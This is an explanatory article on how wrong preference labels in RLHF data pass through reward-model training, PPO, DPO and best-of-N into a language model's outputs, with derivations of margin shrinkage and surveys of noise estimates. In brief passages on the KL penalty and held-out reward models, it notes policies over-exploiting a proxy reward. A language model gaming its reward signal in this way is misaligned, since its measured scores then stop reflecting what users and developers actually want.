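# How wrong preference labels pass through reward-model training into a language model's outputs

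## What is a preference label, and how does it come to shape a language model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model, a program that generates text, using people's judgements of its answers. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then use its scores to adjust the language model. The method became widely known with ChatGPT. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, a longer process in which the leading models of 2026 go through many rounds whose full details their developers have not released.

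The recorded choices set the direction of the adjustment, and some of them wrongly mark the worse answer as the better one. The effect of such an error on the finished model depends on the steps in between.

### From a click to a label

Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator. One answer is a few days and the other is three weeks. An annotator, a person hired to compare answers, chooses the first. The prompt and the two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, form a preference pair. The preference label is the mark that shows which answer the annotator chose.

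The label records much less than what the annotator thought. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe the interface they built at the AI company Anthropic, which also let workers indicate how strongly they preferred an answer. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary choices of equal weight. The rice pair would therefore count as much as a pair whose answers differ only in a turn of phrase. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. For their data on harmful requests, Bai and colleagues asked workers to select the more harmful of two answers, so the answer to reward was the one the worker had not selected.

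Labels also come from other language models and from votes on public comments (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*). A single ranking can produce many labels. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking breaks down into pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so one misplaced answer can produce several wrong labels.

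A flip is a preference label that is the reverse of the correct one. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) represents it by swapping the chosen and rejected answers while leaving the prompt and both texts unchanged. A flipped pair therefore has the same form as a correctly labelled one. The flip rate, ε, is the share of pairs with flipped labels, and it is well above zero in real datasets.

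### How the reward model learns from a label

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer, which predicts the next word, has been replaced by one that outputs a single number. Given a prompt x and an answer y, it returns a score r(x, y). Annotators choose between answers rather than score them, so training has to infer scores from choices, which requires an assumption about how the two are related.

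The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a positive strength p, and sets the chance that a judge prefers the first answer to the second at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score turns this into

P(first preferred to second) = σ(r(x, first) − r(x, second)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 4 gives it 98%. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change these chances, and a score has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0. The model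 also allows for honest disagreement, since even with perfect scores, judges will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, most often when the two scores are close.

Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. For one preference pair, the quantity to reduce is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The difference is how far the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one, and σ converts it into the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice. The negative logarithm turns that probability into a loss, which is close to zero when the probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. Suppose the reward model scores "a few days" 2 points above "three weeks". With the right label, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

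Each training step changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss. This pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. The strength of each push, found by differentiating the loss, is 1 − σ(lead), the probability the reward model gives to the opposite choice. In the rice example it is only 0.12, because the reward model already gave the correct choice a probability of 0.88.

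If the label is flipped, "three weeks" becomes the chosen answer in the formula, its lead is −2, and the loss is 2.13. The step pushes the score of "three weeks" up and the score of "a few days" down, with a force of 0.88. The formula has no term for whether a label is believable, so the flip reverses the direction of the update. In this case it also makes the update about seven times as strong, because the flipped label contradicts what the reward model had learned.

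A reward model uses the same set of parameters for every score, so training it on the rice question pair also shifts the scores of other answers about food storage, and perhaps of other answers with a similar tone. Without these shared parameters, a reward model would be useless on anything new, but they also let a wrong label affect scores outside its own pair.

Developers usually go through the preference data only once, because further passes tend to make the reward model better on the training pairs but worse on new ones. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from each ranking into the dataset separately, each answer came up several times and the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

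### From scores to answers

The language model being tuned is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, and tuning changes these probabilities. Before tuning, the policy might answer the rice question with "a few days" in most samples and "three weeks" in a few.

Ouyang and colleagues and Bai and colleagues both used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy generates an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the answer more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. It does this in small steps, over many thousands of prompts. If a flip has left "three weeks" with the higher score, PPO will raise the probability of that answer without a person checking it first.

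Left to itself, this process would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The policy then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

where π(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the current policy and π_ref(y | x) its probability under the model from which tuning began. An answer that has become much more probable than it was at the start has to earn its place with a higher score. The weight β sets the price: a large β holds the policy near its starting point, and a small one lets it move. Practice varies a good deal here. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty specifically to limit the over-exploitation of the reward model, whereas Bai and colleagues set the weight at 0.001 and suspected that they could have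 done without it. The presence of a KL penalty in a training recipe is thus no proof that it restrains much.

Best-of-N uses the same scores without tuning the language model. The model generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score (Lambert, *Rejection Sampling*). If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the first. Best-of-N is a convenient way to test a reward model because the language model stays the same and errors in the scores can directly change which answer the system returns.

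Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward model there is a policy that maximises the penalised score above, and one can turn the relation around and read a reward off the policy: β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

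loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)) − β log(π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))).

DPO acts directly on the policy's own probabilities. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model, and a flipped label reverses this update just as it reverses the reward model's. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) describes the reward model as explicit in PPO and implicit in DPO. DPO needs less computation because it doesn't require new answers during training. When Ivison and colleagues ran both methods on the same five datasets with 13-billion-parameter models, PPO scored only 0.7 points higher on average over their benchmarks.

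### Answers that nobody labelled

In PPO and best-of-N, the reward model mostly scores texts that no annotator has compared. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that it replaces most of the human feedback that training would otherwise require, so scoring such texts is its purpose. The annotator in the rice example compared two answers, but during PPO the policy may produce dozens of others to the same question, some with a recipe and some with a warning about bacteria, and the reward model has to score each one. It does this by extrapolating from the labelled pairs, so errors it learned from those pairs also affect its scores for many other texts.

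A reward model can misjudge answers unlike those it was trained on, even when its training labels are sound. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a question about how American presidential elections work. One answer was an admission of not knowing, and the other was a fluent explanation containing false figures, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538). The reward models scored the second much higher. The researchers thought this might be because people had written both answers for the test, whereas the training data contained only answers generated by language models.

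The prompts, by contrast, often come from the reward model's training data. Bai and colleagues trained the policy on 137,000 prompts from their preference data and 369,000 written by a language model. According to Ivison and colleagues, most work in the field uses either the reward model's own training prompts or a general pool of expected user queries. *Boosting Deductive Reasoning with Step Signals In RLHF* (2024) reports that PPO generally worked better on prompts from the reward model's training data than on substitutes, possibly because the reward model scored answers to them more accurately. The evidence is thin, because training on the substitutes gave worse results on two of four public logic tests, better results on the other two, and an average about one point lower.

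Reusing the reward model's prompts to train the policy is far from universal. InstructGPT's developers used one set of 33,000 prompts for the reward model and another of 31,000 for PPO, and according to the RLHF Book, they did not document whether the two overlapped. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a first PPO run with 5 million newly collected prompts and reports that quantity alone did not improve the results. When developers do reuse prompts, the policy trains on the same prompts whose preference labels may have been flipped.

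### Four measures

One measure that researchers use to follow an error along this path is the reward model's pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scores the labeler's chosen answer higher. Guessing would give 50%. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models reached 72.4% on the preferences of the contractors whose labels they were trained on, and 69.6% on those of other contractors. Test labels can be wrong too, so a reward model that always scored the better answer higher would still fall short of 100%.

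Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the reward margin, which is one answer's score minus the other's. If the margin in the rice example shrank from 2 to 0.1, accuracy would stay the same, even though the reward model's confidence would fall from 88% to just over 50%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin also predicts how often the reward model should be right, and this prediction can be tested. Bai and colleagues grouped test pairs by margin and found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were right about as often as the formula predicts.

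The other two measures apply to the policy's answers. The proxy reward is the score that training or selection tries to raise, so it can't be used to check itself. Researchers hold back a more trusted score, the gold reward, which may come from people or a stronger reward model, and see whether it rises too. Bai and colleagues ran a weaker version of this check. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned the policy against one model and evaluated it with the other. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the held-out model's scores were lower. Both models could share the same errors, so the true gap may have been wider.

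Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, a person or another language model, prefers one model's answer to another's. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the untuned GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge, so win rates from two experiments are comparable only if the experiments used the same opponent and judge.

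## How many preference labels are wrong, and why?

Published estimates of the share of wrong preference labels range from under 2% to nearly 50%. Datasets differ in quality, but much of the spread arises because researchers use "noise" to mean several different things and compare labels with different standards of truth.

### Slips, disagreements and faults

In the rice example, an annotator who knows that three weeks is too long might still click on that answer because she misread it or was in a hurry. We can judge this kind of slip against the choice she would make on a careful second look or, in this case, against the facts about food storage.

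Suppose instead that both answers say "a few days", but one is five words long and the other includes a paragraph about bacteria. One annotator may prefer the short answer and another the long one without either making a mistake. When annotators disagree because their preferences differ, there is no correct label until someone sets a rule for choosing it, such as siding with the majority. The flip rate then depends on that rule.

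A fault in collecting or processing the data can make the recorded label differ from the annotator's choice. For example, she picks the better answer, but a program saves the two answers in the wrong order. In these cases, the right label is the one she chose, so anyone who still has the original record can count the errors exactly.

All of these look the same in the finished dataset. When two people label a pair differently, one may have made a mistake or they may want different things, and there is good evidence that the second happens often. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes three experts who evaluated AI answers on mental health. They agreed poorly on every factor, and on boundaries and ethical disclaimers they agreed less than chance would produce. Careless scoring would lower agreement to chance but not below it. The study attributes the pattern to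 the experts' different clinical frameworks.

Ordinary raters also differ in partly predictable ways. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. People with more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ratings, and more educated people tended to give lower ones. Most of the variance came from the prompts, while raters' traits and the interactions between those traits explained about 7%.

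Agreement between annotators also depends on the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the disagreement over the overall preference was probably about how to weigh helpfulness against safety.

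### People who contradict themselves

The same person sometimes gives the same text different scores, which differences in values can't explain. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing datasets for such cases. One annotator had rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello", a standard offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning that the person has no preference to report but has to enter something. In such cases no right label exists, so asking the person again can't recover one.

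In PRISM, the dataset with the greeting, the same person gave near-identical items scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 pairs. These are ratings on a scale, so a 15-point change would have reversed a choice between two answers only if their scores were close.

The claim that 18.6% of harm labels change when researchers filter out inconsistent raters comes from the same paper. Those labels are majority verdicts on whether a prompt is harmful, so they are not preference labels. Using the *PluriHarms* ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority view. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two results together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

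Even the 11.3% figure is hard to apply to other data, because Li and colleagues deliberately filled their dataset with borderline prompts, where a few votes can change the majority. Their consistency measure is also questionable. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within one type of harm with how much they vary across random sets of prompts, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones of the same type could count as inconsistent. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so filtering makes the verdicts stricter, but the data don't establish that the stricter verdicts are right. The difference in scores does suggest that inconsistent ratings may lean in one direction instead of cancelling out.

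### What an agreement rate can reveal

Anthropic's researchers agreed with crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time in HH-RLHF, the dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This is the most cited figure for preference pairs. Bai and colleagues let the workers apply their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", and vetted them on the quality of their writing, not their labels.

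The 63% figure comes from about 320 pairs, so sampling error alone is around 5 percentage points in either direction. The researchers also suspected that their sample was poor, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

Shen and colleagues cite higher agreement for earlier datasets: 76% with the recorded preferences for a summarisation dataset, and 73% between annotators for the instruction-following data behind InstructGPT. They suspect that HH-RLHF had more label noise to begin with than some other datasets, because reward models trained on it lost confidence faster as the researchers flipped more labels. But the answers in each HH-RLHF pair also tend to be very similar, which could make a reward model less confident even if the labels were right.

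None of these percentages is an accuracy rate. To turn agreement into an error rate, one has to assume something about both sides. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two people err independently at rates a and b. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab.

For HH-RLHF, the researchers and crowdworkers disagreed on 37% of pairs. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong on all of those pairs. If both groups erred equally often, the formula gives an error rate of about 25% for each. Under the same assumption, 73% agreement implies an error rate of 16%, and 76% implies 14%.

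These conversions count every genuine difference of opinion as a mistake, which makes the estimated error rate too high. Mistakes that labelers share make the estimate too low, because they don't show up as disagreements. For example, Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work, and two people who both fail to test a link will agree on the wrong answer.

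### Models and software as the yardstick

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists noise rates from earlier work that range from 15% to about 42%. Only one entry, 19 to 37% for crowdworkers on MT-Bench (a set of test questions for chatbots), describes human annotators. The lowest and highest rates come from language models acting as judges, and the other entries come from reward models. Papers often quote such ranges as if they described human annotators.

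Gao and colleagues define a noisy preference as one that disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. For a reward model, the noise rate is in effect the share of human labels it fails to match. So if the human label is wrong and the reward model scores the better answer higher, the mismatch still counts as the reward model's error.

In the list, language-model judges disagreed with HH-RLHF's labels on roughly 28 to 30% of pairs, which makes an error rate of 37% look high. By the formula above, if the judges and the crowdworkers err independently and the labels are right more often than not, the labels' error rate can't exceed the rate of disagreement. An error rate of 37% would therefore require the judges and the crowdworkers to make many of the same mistakes, which is possible if, for instance, both favour longer answers.

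A newer estimate, by Pan, Yang and colleagues in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), puts the noise in HH-RLHF at 39%. They used Cleanlab, an open-source library that looks for labels that conflict with a model's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The flagged labels are only suspected errors, because no person checked whether they were wrong.

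Another problem is that the analysis seems to have treated each answer as a separate item, since its sample count of 321,600 is exactly twice HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. A poor answer that beat a worse one is still labeled "chosen", but a model given only that answer may reasonably predict "rejected".

The results for other datasets fit this explanation. Cleanlab flagged 47.77% of the samples in SHP, a set of Reddit comment pairs. It flagged only 3.58% in HelpSteer, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 1.44% in PKU-SafeRLHF, where Pan and colleagues could use scores given to individual answers. Gao and colleagues list a reward model that disagreed with SHP's labels only 26.3% of the time. That would be very unlikely if 47.77% of the labels were flipped, because they would then be almost random.

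For HH-RLHF, about 25% is a reasonable working figure for baseline noise, though the true rate could be much higher or lower. The figure is an inference from a small sample, and part of it is probably disagreement rather than error.

### Two hundred swapped choices

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether 50 annotators recruited online would notice if the system recorded the opposite of what they chose. The method comes from psychological research on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps a person's choice and sees whether the person objects.

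Each participant read 20 short exchanges from HH-RLHF, each with two possible answers side by side, and picked the better answer. On ten of the 20 trials, a new page then showed one answer and asked for a written justification. This was the answer the participant had picked on six of those trials, and the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one," on the other four. The page showed no A or B label and didn't repeat the comparison.

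This produced 200 swapped choices, and participants explicitly objected to only 9% of them. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One had chosen an answer explaining how Lucifer came to be linked with Venus, the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

"Unnoticed" is slightly too strong for the 91%, because the two language models that classified the justifications counted a detection only if the participant explicitly wrote that this was not the answer they had selected. Criticism of the displayed answer didn't count. Some justifications drew on the answer the participant had originally picked, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in some cases only in a final questionnaire. The distinction makes little difference to a dataset, since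 an annotator who has doubts but doesn't report them leaves the wrong label in place.

The experiment shows that asking annotators to justify a recorded choice is a weak safeguard against reversed labels, since 91% of the reversals went unchallenged. Because Wu reversed all 200 choices on purpose, the experiment doesn't measure what share of labels are ordinarily wrong. If a software fault reversed 100 labels in a dataset of 10,000 and the annotators reviewed every label in this way, about 91 wrong labels would remain, or 0.91% of the dataset. The experiment doesn't measure how often such faults occur. It also doesn't measure how often participants would have changed their minds, because they didn't repeat their original comparisons.

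In Wu's study, participants' own choices matched the HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, less than the 63% that Bai and colleagues found. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Wu used only short answers and a different group of people.

### When the dataset itself is at fault

UltraFeedback is a large dataset in which GPT-4 scored answers from several language models, and developers turn the scores into preference pairs. Wu recounts that a scoring bug went undiscovered for months after release, until someone inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

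This doesn't mean the flip rate is nearly 50%. When two answers are about equally good, a small correction can change which one is preferred even if the old label wasn't clearly wrong. Still, a processing fault can do more damage than a tired annotator who gets some pairs wrong, because faulty code repeats its error wherever the same conditions occur. More careful annotators would not have helped here, since the fault was in the scoring.

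### Adding flips to labels that are already noisy

Most experiments on label noise start with an existing dataset and reverse a random share of its labels. Some of those labels were wrong to begin with, and reversing them makes them right. With baseline noise ε₀ and injected noise ε, a label ends up wrong if exactly one of the two errors affects it, so the formula for disagreement between two people applies again:

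total noise = ε₀ + ε − 2ε₀ε.

If 25 of 100 labels are wrong and an experimenter reverses 10 of the 100 at random, on average 7.5 right labels become wrong and 2.5 wrong ones become right. That leaves 30 wrong labels, so reversing 10% of the labels raises the error rate by only 5 percentage points.

| Baseline noise | Total with 1% injected | Total with 10% injected | Total with 20% injected |
|---|---|---|---|
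| 0% | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 15.7% | 22% | 29% |
| 25% | 25.5% | 30% | 35% |
| 37% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 42.2% |

Rearranging the formula gives 1 − 2 × total = (1 − 2ε₀)(1 − 2ε). The left side is the surplus of right labels over wrong ones, as a share of the dataset. Flipping 10% of the labels removes a fifth of this surplus, whatever the baseline noise. The surplus falls from 100% to 80% on a clean dataset, and from 50% to 40% on one with 25% baseline noise.

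An experiment's "0% noise" condition is therefore rarely free of wrong labels. When Wu trains reward models on HH-RLHF with 10% of the labels reversed, the error rates being compared are probably closer to 30% and 25% than to 10% and zero. Gao and colleagues have a gold reward model label every pair before they add errors. Their noise rates need no correction for existing errors, but only because they treat that model's preferences as the truth.

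The formula also assumes that the experimenter reverses labels at random. If the experimenter mainly reverses doubtful labels, more of the reversals correct wrong labels, and the number of wrong labels rises by less than the formula predicts.

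## What does a flipped label do to the reward a model learns?

If labels flip at random, a reward model with enough data still scores the better answer in each pair higher, but by a smaller margin. The Bradley–Terry formula can be used to calculate how much the margin shrinks.

### What the reward model fits

Suppose 90% of annotators would choose "a few days" over "three weeks" in the rice example, and call this share p. After each choice, a fault reverses the label with probability ε, regardless of the question and the answer chosen. A label can then favour "a few days" in two ways: the annotator chose it and the label stayed as it was, or she chose "three weeks" and the label flipped. The probability of such a label is

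q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the same noise model. With 10% flips, q is 0.82.

The reward model sees only the labels, so it fits q instead of p. Each label for "a few days" pushes the margin m up with a force of 1 − σ(m), and each label for "three weeks" pushes it down with a force of σ(m). With unlimited labels, the margin settles where the two balance:

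q(1 − σ(m)) = (1 − q)σ(m).

This gives σ(m) = q, so m = log(q / (1 − q)). Without flips, the margin in the rice example is log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. It falls to 2.11 with 1% flips, 1.82 with 5%, 1.52 with 10% and 1.05 with 20%.

Flips shrink the lead over an even split by the factor 1 − 2ε, just as they shrink a dataset's surplus of right labels:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

As long as the flip rate ε is below one half, the preference probability after flips, q, stays on the same side of one half as the original probability, p, so the answer most annotators prefer keeps the higher score. When ε is one half, the labels are random and the score margin is zero. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove the same relation for DPO in *ROPO*. Flips change the preference probability by 2ε|p − ½|, so the change is largest for clear-cut pairs.

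### A ceiling on the margin

If every annotator would choose "a few days", training on clean labels would push the reward margin up without limit. If 10% of the labels are flipped to favour "three weeks", the margin stops at log(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20. With a flip rate of ε, no margin can exceed log((1 − ε) / ε), however bad the rejected answer is.

| Annotators who prefer the better answer | No flips | 1% flips | 5% flips | 10% flips | 20% flips |
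|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 2.11 | 1.82 | 1.52 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.90 | 2.77 | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| 100% (the ceiling) | no limit | 4.60 | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

Large margins lose proportionally more than small ones. With 10% of labels flipped, a pair with 60% annotator agreement loses about 20% of its margin, a pair with 90% agreement loses 31%, and a pair with 99% agreement loses 54%. With 1% flipped, the losses are 2%, 4% and 15%, so even a low flip rate noticeably shrinks the margin when annotators almost all agree. Near a tie, the margin shrinks to about 1 − 2ε times its original size, where ε is the flip rate.

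The scores therefore become worse at separating a bad answer from a terrible one. The margins of the 90% and 99% pairs differ by 2.40 without flips, but by only about 0.6 with 10% flips.

Errors already in a dataset lower the ceiling before an experimenter flips any labels. If a quarter of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong at random, the ceiling would be 1.10, and flipping a random 10% of the labels would lower it to 0.85. These figures are only a rough guide, because the dataset's real errors are unlikely to be spread so evenly.

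Trained reward models behave broadly as the formula predicts. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, the models' probabilities gathered around 0.5 instead of crossing it. Wu estimated that the average margin halves at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). In the derivation, that rate is about 8% for the 99% pair, 19% for the 90% pair and 25% for a near tie, which is the maximum for any pair. DeBERTa's rate is within this range, but Gemma's is above it. Perhaps Gemma's training ended before the margins on clean labels reached full size, which would leave less for the flips to remove.

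### How many more labels the same precision takes

With limited data, flips also make it harder to tell which answer is better. If 55% of annotators prefer the first answer in a pair, the share of n labels that favor it has a standard error of about 0.5 / √n, which is 2.5 percentage points for 400 labels. The first answer's 5-point lead over an even split is then two standard errors.

Flipping 10% of the labels reduces the lead to 4 points and leaves the standard error almost unchanged. Reaching a lead of two standard errors now takes 625 labels, 1.56 times as many as without the flips.

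For near-tied pairs, a flip rate of ε multiplies the information in each label by (1 − 2ε)², where information means how much the label narrows the estimate of the margin. The same precision therefore takes 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.04 times as many with 1% flips, 1.23 with 5%, 1.56 with 10% and 2.78 with 20%. With 10% flips, 10,000 labels give about as much information as 6,400 clean ones.

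Flips raise the number of labels needed to estimate the true margin by a larger factor for a clear-cut pair. If 90% of annotators agree, the multipliers at the same four rates are 1.11, 1.65, 2.56 and 5.94. A large margin is estimated from how rarely annotators choose the worse answer, and flips make those rare choices hard to tell from false ones. Finding out which answer is better still takes few labels, because the lead is so wide.

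Chowdhury and colleagues get the same factor, 1 / (1 − 2ε)², in a guarantee for DPO on simplified policies. They assume the developer knows the flip rate and corrects the loss for it, and they extend the correction to reward models. Without a correction, more labels only make the estimate of the shrunken margin more precise. A million labels with 10% flips would still give the rice pair a margin of 1.52.

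### Where real training departs from the derivation

The derivation assumes that flips are unrelated to content, but according to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), real annotation errors are more common in pairs where the annotator only slightly prefers one answer. Near ties therefore lose more of their margin than the average flip rate implies, and clear-cut pairs lose less.

Label errors that cluster in one kind of pair can reverse a margin, not just shrink it. Suppose one pair in six has a flip rate of 60% and the rest have none, so the dataset's average flip rate is 10%. In the affected pairs, an answer that 90% of annotators prefer wins only 42% of the labels. Its margin is −0.32, so the reward model learns the wrong order, and more labels of the same kind make that result more certain.

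Liang and colleagues argue that noise which reverses one label more often than the other needs no separate treatment, because the order of the answers is arbitrary. Their argument holds for the answers' position, but it doesn't cover errors that depend on their content, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer.

The derivation also assumes many labels for each comparison, but a typical preference dataset has only one, so the observed share for each pair is either 0 or 1. Taken alone, a pair's loss keeps falling as the margin grows in the recorded direction, so a reward model that trains for long enough can memorise individual flipped labels. Shared parameters work against this by making the reward model average over similar pairs.

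A result from Shen and colleagues suggests that this averaging is incomplete. They measured calibration error, the typical gap between the probability a reward model assigns and how often it is right. On UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% of them flipped. If the model trained on the original labels had learned the correct margins, training on flipped labels would have produced an underconfident model and increased the error. The fall suggests that the original model's margins were too large.

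This also assumes that the reward model can match the observed probabilities. In the model, if A's score leads B's by 2.20 and B's leads C's by 2.20, then A's must lead C's by about 4.39. After 10% of the labels are flipped at random, they imply leads of 1.52 for A over B, 1.52 for B over C and 2.09 for A over C. The first two add up to 3.03, so no set of three scores fits all the comparisons. Randomly flipped labels therefore don't follow the Bradley–Terry model even when the annotators' own choices follow it exactly, and training can only fit them approximately.

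If annotators compare every answer with every other equally often, the compromise keeps the right order, because flips pull every answer's share of wins towards one half in the same proportion. If they skip some pairs, the order can come out wrong. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer A to C, 90% prefer D to C, and 90% prefer B to D, and they compare no other pairs. With C's score set at 0, clean labels give A 4.60 and B 4.39. Flipping only 1% of labels gives A 3.90 and B 4.22, which puts B above A.

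The preferred answer still wins each recorded comparison, but A and B have swapped places in the order. The mistake matters little here, because only 55% of annotators would prefer A to B if they compared them directly. However, flips are guaranteed to preserve the order only of answers that annotators have compared directly.

Even without flipped labels, a reward model can rank two directly compared options in the wrong order when people's preferences don't fit a single scale. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026), annotators slightly prefer A to B and A to C, but prefer B to C five times as strongly. With margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 and C at 0, the Bradley–Terry fit scores A at about 0.27 and B at about 0.33, which ranks B above A.

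### What Im and Li prove about new prompts

The balance described above is where training would eventually settle, but developers usually stop earlier. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses the early steps of training for DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. It uses a simplified task in which every prompt has the same two possible one-token answers (a token is a word or part of a word).

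The language model represents each prompt as a vector of d numbers. In the theory, these vectors form two clusters, one for prompts where the first answer is right and one for prompts where the second is. Vectors in the same cluster point in roughly the same direction, and the two clusters point in different directions. The proof tracks how the model's last layer learns to separate the clusters.

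Early in training, the layer moves along the difference between the average vector of the prompts labelled for the first answer and that of the prompts labelled for the second. Flipping each label at random with probability ε puts some prompts in the wrong group. On average, this multiplies the length of the difference by 1 − 2ε but leaves its direction unchanged, and the direction alone determines which answer the model favours. Flips therefore do little harm until the difference is so short that chance variation in the sample can substantially change its direction.

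For N preference pairs, Im and Li prove that the share of new pairs the model gets wrong stays below c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))) as long as

ε ≤ ½ − O( ((2 + γ) / γ) √(log N / N) ).

Here γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed, c is a constant, and O stands for a constant factor. The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 4/N − 8/(N²d²). As N grows, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of pairs needed for a given flip rate grows at least in proportion to 1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²), which again includes the factor (1 − 2ε)².

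The theorem requires at least 25 pairs, vectors of at least 64 numbers, few training steps and well-separated clusters. One separation requirement holds only if the cluster centres are at least 157° apart, almost in opposite directions. Another limits the angle according to the number of pairs, and both can be met only with more than e²⁴ pairs, about 26 billion.

Real data look very different. For Llama-3.1-8B, Im and Li report vectors averaging about 140 in length, with cluster centres only 5.1 apart on one dataset and 18.3 apart on another. If these measurements use the same scale, the centres are less than 10° apart. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular safe flip rate.

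Their experiments support the mechanism. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on statements about AI behaviour, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels in steps of 5 percentage points. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate on the dataset with better-separated clusters. On the other dataset, it began a nearly linear decline towards 50% sooner. A model with 3 billion parameters separated the clusters less well and was less robust, while an instruction-tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model separated them best and was the most robust. Three models of these sizes are too few to show that much larger ones would tolerate more flips.

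Im and Li expect the theorem to apply when flip rates vary from pair to pair, with the average rate as ε. This seems too optimistic if the errors concentrate on one kind of prompt, because they could then change the direction of the difference between the averages as well as shorten it. The proof also doesn't cover a separately trained reward model, but the mechanism probably applies there too because the losses have the same form.

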